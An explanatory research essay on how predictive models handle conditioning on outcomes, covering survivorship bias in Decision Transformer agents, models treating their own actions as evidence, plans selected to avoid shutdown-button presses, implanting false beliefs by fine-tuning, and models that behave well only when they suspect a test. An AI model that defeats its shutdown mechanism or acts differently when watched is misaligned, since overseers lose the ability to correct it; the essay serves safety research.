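They expect careful prompting to produce, at best, work that an exceptional group of people could achieve in ideal conditions. Asking for anything beyond that level implies that an AI wrote it.

A prompted version of the erasure event has a similar weakness. People could commit to ignoring the model's answer whenever a quantum random number generator produces a certain number, then prompt the model with a report that the number came up. Unlike a real erasure, which depends only on the generator, a reported one also depends on whether the report is true. The model may infer that a deceptive AI hacked the generator or tricked people about the result.

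### Asking for the plan that succeeded

People often want a model to describe something that worked. Suppose 1,000 people each try to increase their savings over a year. Of these, 900 invest cautiously, and each has a 1% chance of tripling their money and otherwise gains 10%. The other 100 each bet everything on a long shot, with a 20% chance of tripling their money and an 80% chance of losing it all. Everyone who triples their money writes an article about how they did it.

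Nine of these articles come from cautious investors and 20 from gamblers. A model prompted with the headline "How I tripled my savings in a year" should therefore describe the long shot 69% of the time. This accurately predicts what such an article would contain, but it's bad advice, because the long shot returns an average of 60p for every pound, while cautious investing returns £1.12.

The headline has the same effect as the device that switches an agent off whenever its lottery ticket loses, because both remove the losers from consideration. But the model doesn't choose the plan with the best chance of success. It follows

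P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

so a plan that many people try can dominate the answer even if it rarely works.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found this problem in a popular way of building agents. Developers collect recordings of past episodes, each with its total reward, and train a network to predict the next action from the current situation and that total. To use the network as an agent, someone enters a high total and has it take the actions it predicts. Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

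In their simplest test, the agent has three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the third never pays exactly 1. The recordings come from a player who chose at random. In 300 episodes, about 100 players take the sure payment and receive 1, and about 50 receive 1 by gambling. If somebody enters a target of 1, the agent therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

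2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

It would get exactly what it was aiming for by never gambling. More recordings wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, such an agent can reliably reach a target only if the target carries no information about the environment's luck:

P(state | actions so far, target reached) = P(state | actions so far)

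A hidden die behind a shutdown button needs the same kind of independence. Total reward lacks it whenever luck contributes to the total.

Their repaired agent, ESPER, uses targets that luck can't affect. It groups the recordings by how the player behaved and labels each recording with its group's average reward. To keep luck out of the grouping, training adjusts the groups until they no longer help a second network predict the environment's random moves. In the three-action game, each group can consist of the recordings with the same action. Even a winning gamble then has the label −2.5, so an agent with a target of 1 never imitates it.

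The table shows each agent's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. The 2048 game is a simplified version of the number puzzle. The last column shows Conservative Q-Learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action instead of imitating successful players.

| Task | Target is the total reward | ESPER | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
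| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

On 2048, the agent that aimed for a total reward did no better with all 5 million frames of recordings than with 5% of them. ESPER also scored 0.99 at Connect Four. The paper gives the other agent's score at that game as 0.8 in one place and at most 0.2 in another.

### Models that take their own actions as evidence

The agent treats the target as evidence about what will happen, even though entering a target doesn't make the environment more favorable. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had already explained this in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) as a case of a more general mistake, in which a model treats its own actions as observations.

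The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings that leave out what the expert knew. While watching the expert, the model can correctly infer that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. If the model takes the expert's place, it has to pick a box at random, but it draws the same inference from its own pick and becomes certain it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. If it instead treats its pick as an intervention, the pick is no evidence of where the prize is, and the model correctly predicts one half.

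The mistake can get worse with experience. In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the expert begins with a probability of 0.2 that machine 3 is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses.

If the model treats its choice of machine 3 as an intervention, it learns only from the loss. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 isn't the best, so the probability that machine 3 is the best falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. If the model treats the choice as the expert's, it also learns from the choice, because an expert is six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds, and the probability rises to 0.33. Each time the model chooses machine 3 again and loses, the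 odds double again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each kind of model, and machine 1 was the best in every run. The model that treated its choices as evidence played machine 3 on 19 of the 20 turns in one run and won five times. It mostly played machine 2 in another run and settled on machine 1 in the third. The model that treated its choices as interventions settled on machine 1 in all three runs.

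A language model's own words are actions too. Ortega and colleagues imagine an AI at a fast-food restaurant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. It accepts the correction that there are only tacos, then offers cheeseburgers again because it has taken its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu. The mistake matters little unless the user's words leave the facts unclear. Training a model on its own text reinforces its errors.

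Developers can fix this by training the model with an expert who has the missing information. The model acts first, then the expert reveals what they would have done. Training scores the model on how well it predicted the expert's action, but the model's own action affects what happens next. The model therefore learns that its past actions don't reflect the missing information. Developers who have only recordings can't do this, because once the model departs from a recording, they don't know what the expert would have done next. Ortega and colleagues left that problem open. Paster and colleagues avoid the need for a causal model by restricting the agent to targets that don't depend on luck.

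### Who does the selecting

None of these models has a correlation incentive, because that arises only when something compares options and keeps the one with the best score. The model that describes a long shot gains nothing if the reader takes the bet. The agent in the three-action game gambles a third of the time because a third of the successful players did, not because gambling scores better. The person writing the prompts, however, might compare options and keep the best-scoring one.

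Suppose a company uses a predictive model to choose a plan for its robot. For each plan, the company gives the model a description and a log of the following year in which nobody pressed the shutdown button, then asks how the year went. The three candidates are a safe plan worth 9, the plan with a 20% chance of a fault that overseers always catch, and the lottery ticket with a device that presses the button after a loss.

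| Plan | Forecast, given a log with no press | Forecast, with the button forced to stay up |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 9 | 9 |
| Plan with a possible fault | 10 | 8 |
| Ticket and device | 100 | 1 |

All the forecasts in the middle column are correct. But if the company adopts the plan with the best forecast, it buys the ticket and builds the device, and its robot ends up switched off 99 times in 100. If the company also lets a program search thousands of plans, the program could find such a device without anyone having thought of it.

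The company could try to describe an intervention in the prompt by adding a report that somebody cut the shutdown button's wires before the year began. That would explain why nobody managed to press the button, so the model would no longer have to infer that the plan went well. But the model might then infer something about the kind of company that cuts the wires of its own shutdown button.

Hubinger and colleagues also warn about this kind of selection. If people always choose the action whose predicted camera footage shows the happiest people, they may choose one that only makes people look happy on camera. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using predictors to forecast the work of human researchers instead of using them to choose actions directly.

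Selection can also happen during training. A model that learns only to predict existing documents gains nothing by changing the world, because the documents are already written. But if developers then reward it for results and discard the runs that people stopped, it can acquire a correlation incentive. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues didn't know whether a model fine-tuned with human feedback still only predicts, and their proposals for keeping a model safe apply only if it does.

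### Making a model believe an inserted fact

Developers could try to edit a model's beliefs instead of relying on a prompt that it may doubt. Armstrong preferred changing an AI's values to changing its beliefs, partly because the AI might discover that its beliefs had been edited. Recent experiments have tested how robust edited beliefs are.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of giving Meta's Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 candidates. The second directly altered the parts of the network associated with the fact. The third was to fine-tune the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

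The prompted models readily used the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when challenged. Altering the network directly worked poorly throughout. The fine-tuned models usually kept their beliefs through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. They also mostly kept them when the researchers told them their latest training had included something false. Making a fine-tuned Qwen model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on its beliefs.

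Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief inside the networks. Classifiers that separate true statements from false ones usually classified the inserted facts as true, whether they came from prompts or from fine-tuning. But classifiers trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods detected most of them, missing only some of the most plausible ones. One classifier relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the network may represent some implanted facts much as it represents hypotheses. This doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves them, since the invented documents also had an unusual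 style.

A single sentence doesn't determine what else changes in a world where it is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues settle such questions by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, and basing the documents on them. For a fact such as "nobody presses the button", these paragraphs would have to include a reason, such as that the robot never does anything alarming or that the button is out of order. Fine-tuning on the first version would lead a model to predict sound plans, but fine-tuning on the second would not.

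Fine-tuning also takes a separate run for every new set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) avoids this by training a single model to treat the contents of a marked slot in its prompt as true. Each training document presupposed a fact, which was stated in the slot before it. Some of these facts were true, so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the slot with falsehood.

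A belief counted only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, and the tests used facts that the model hadn't seen in training. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B passed 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model often acted on an inserted fact but nearly always mentioned where it came from, while the trained model treated it more like background knowledge.

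The trained model still gave way under pressure more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. Its scores rose when Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded it for not mentioning the slot, but they note that this might only have taught it not to reveal its source. They therefore used a tool that translates activity inside the network into words. When the original model processed false facts, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained models, these words came up about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

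It isn't clear how well these methods will work on more capable models. Sutradhar and Roger tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and suspect that inserting facts will be harder in larger ones, because these have more knowledge and may detect that an inserted fact conflicts with it. Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning on documents works better on larger models.

Most of the questions in both studies are about a fact's consequences, such as how a baking temperature affects a bakery's maintenance budget. Observing a fact and forcing it to be true often have the same consequences, so the answers wouldn't show whether the model treats the fact as observed or forced. A better test would ask about the fact's causes, for example by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the robot's plan having been sound after learning that nobody pressed the button.

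### Models that suspect a test

Sutradhar and Roger hoped that inserted facts would help researchers test models that behave well only when they think they are being tested. They inserted facts about the model's own situation into scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. Using the slot did not clearly work better than putting the same words in an ordinary prompt. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the models believed these facts, because a model that was only playing along could have behaved the same way.

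Reading the text in which a model plans its actions is one way to find out whether it suspects a test, but this method may be becoming less reliable. Pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Testers can't stop a model from suspecting a test just by writing that the situation is real. Suppose half of a model's conversations are tests, testers include such an assurance in 20% of them, and ordinary users include one in 1% of theirs. A model that reads the assurance should raise its estimate that it is in a test from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%.

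Testers can also give a model a false fact by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet.
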